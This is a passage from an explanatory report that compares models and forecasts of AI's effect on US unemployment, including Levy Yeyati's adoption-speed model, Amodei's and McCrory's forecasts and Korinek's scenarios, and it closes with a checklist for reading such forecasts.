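### When adoption outruns adjustment

The argument about speed is easier to examine in a model. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds the eventual amount of automation fixed at 35% of labor tasks and changes only how quickly firms adopt it. Displaced workers have to retrain or otherwise find their way into other work, and the economy can move only a limited number of them each year. The number who succeed is:

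M = Z · (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of displaced workers still waiting, Z is the maximum number the economy can absorb in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would complete the move if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year and, in the main case, Z at 2.625% of the workforce. If 1% of the workforce is waiting, about 1.0% can move in a year, so the typical wait is about a year. If 10% is waiting, only 2.6% can move, and the wait approaches four years. As the wait grows, more people leave the labor force for disability benefits or retirement.

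Levy Yeyati compares two transitions, in which adoption takes either 14.6 or 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. At its peak, the slower transition displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year and the faster one almost 9%. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force is 8.0% in the slower transition and 26.0% in the faster one. Both transitions eventually displace the same number of people, so the workers who leave make up about 2.5% of the original workforce in the slower one and 8.2% in the faster one. None of these workers would appear in the unemployment rate.

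The data behind the model support the direction of this result better than its size. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to reproduce the 8.0%, using a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced workers, so that figure is not a prediction. The survey recorded people's status only once, so it can't show whether those who had left the labor force would return, and some of them may have found another job before leaving. The model's retraining speed is based on people in federal training programs, who aren't typical of displaced workers.

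Nobody has measured Z, the most important number in the model. Levy Yeyati treats it as a scenario and acknowledges that this is the main empirical limitation. Halving it raises the share who leave on the *slower* path to 24.4%, almost as much as the faster path does in the main case. The federal programs trained 37,119 displaced workers in a recent year, while the main case assumes that about 4.5 million people a year can move into new work by all routes. Without an estimate of how quickly the other routes reach capacity, the model can't show which pace is too fast.

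Under the model, the decline of bootmaking or farming is useful evidence about AI only if the number of people displaced each year, relative to the openings elsewhere, is similar, not just the total number of jobs eventually lost.

Other models give reason to doubt that unemployment fades steadily after a shock. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a market that starts with 250 positions, where AI workers compete with people for jobs. When AI costs 70% of a human wage, unemployment at first rises 8.3 points above its level without AI. The gap narrows to 2.9 points by the middle of the run as dismissed workers find jobs and firms expand. An observer who saw only the first half would have expected the gap to close, but it widens to 4.5 points by the end.

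In the same simulation, 94% of dismissed workers found work again at some point, although unemployment stayed higher. When dismissals were banned, AI still reduced human employment by about 40% as much as it did when they were allowed, because it took new openings that people would have filled. These results follow from rules that the researchers chose, so they are not estimates for the United States, but they show that a high re-employment rate among dismissed workers is compatible with a lasting loss of jobs.

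### Prominent forecasts compared

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces how it has changed. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later, he put more weight on people becoming more productive at the tasks AI couldn't do. In June 2026, he returned to the warning, saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property" of the technology.

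Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not had a significant effect on the US labor market. Unemployment was no worse among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts have different horizons, so both could be right, although Lichtenberg presents McCrory's analysis as a rebuttal of Amodei. McCrory is also one of the five economists behind the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which diverge almost entirely after 2027. Even the extreme scenario would show little effect by mid-2027.

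| Forecast | Outcome and horizon | Baseline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years | No historical rate; AI as a general substitute for labor | Open until May 2030; the rate was 4.2% in June 2026 |
| McCrory, July 2026 | No noticeable rise caused by AI within a year | Recent data on exposed occupations | Open until July 2027 |
| Economists surveyed, if AI progress is rapid | Unemployment of 6% in both 2030 and 2050 | Judgment, starting from 4% in 2025 | Survey closed in February 2026 |
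| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9% in 2030, by scenario | 3.8% without AI; past job switching and task creation in the mildest case | They rule out none of the three |

The survey figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which polled 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. According to its abstract, the median respondent in each group expected only small declines in labor force participation by 2030, in line with the aging of the population. The 6% figure applies only to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so it is not economists' unconditional forecast.

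Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the same economists expected participation in the rapid scenario to fall from 62.6% of adults in 2025 to 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. With unemployment at 6%, about 55.5% of adults would have a job in 2030, down from 60.1%. If the same share had jobs but participation had stayed at 62.6%, unemployment would be 11.4%, inside Amodei's range. Aging explains part of the fall in participation, so this comparison overstates AI's effect. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between 6% and 10% comes from the choice of outcome.

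Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the 11.9% is the result of a set of assumptions, not an outcome they consider likely. One assumption is how easily people move between office work and other jobs. The mildest scenario uses the switching rate from 2010–19, when about 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found a job found it in another kind of occupation. Those years were almost all part of one long expansion, so even this rate may be too optimistic for a period of heavy displacement. The other two scenarios use a half and a quarter of the measure derived from this rate, and no past episode supports those fractions.

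How quickly wages adjust has an even larger effect. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 15.2% if pay in cognitive occupations adjusts very slowly but only 3.1% if it adjusts at once. In the second case, pay in those occupations ends up 42% lower than it would have been without AI, so a forecast of low unemployment can still mean severe losses for workers. British handloom weavers' earnings similarly collapsed before their jobs disappeared.

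Estimates from banks and financial firms are harder to compare because many of them don't forecast unemployment. Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, for example, predicted in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues match that forecast to their middle scenario, but the scenario's 4.6% unemployment rate for 2030 comes from their own model, not from Goldman Sachs. An economist at Moody's Analytics, a financial research firm, told Fortune (2025) that AI's effect had been modest so far, but that jobs would decline outright if investors' hopes for AI were even a quarter right. The economist gave no number or date, so the forecast can't be checked.

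*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* records a bet on whether US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%, which can be settled from a published statistic. The bet doesn't test the larger claims about AI, since a financial crisis could push unemployment above 8% and AI could remove many jobs after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The scenarios for AI's economic effects may take longer to tell apart.

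### A checklist for reading a forecast

1. **Find the exact outcome.** Check whether it is unemployment, employment, hours or pay, and whether a single month would count.
2. **Find the date and any condition.** A forecast for a rapid-progress scenario needs a separate estimate of how likely that scenario is.
3. **Look up the years in the baseline.** If it starts in 1948, add the 1930s and see how much the answer changes.
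4. **Find out how someone produced the older figures.** Repeat the calculation with another series, such as Romer's instead of Lebergott's.
5. **Count separate slumps, not years.** Ten bad years in a row are one event.
6. **Separate measured numbers from chosen ones.** This matters most for how fast AI spreads, how many workers the economy can absorb and how much new work appears.
7. **Ask where displaced people would be counted.** If they stop looking for work, the unemployment rate will miss them.
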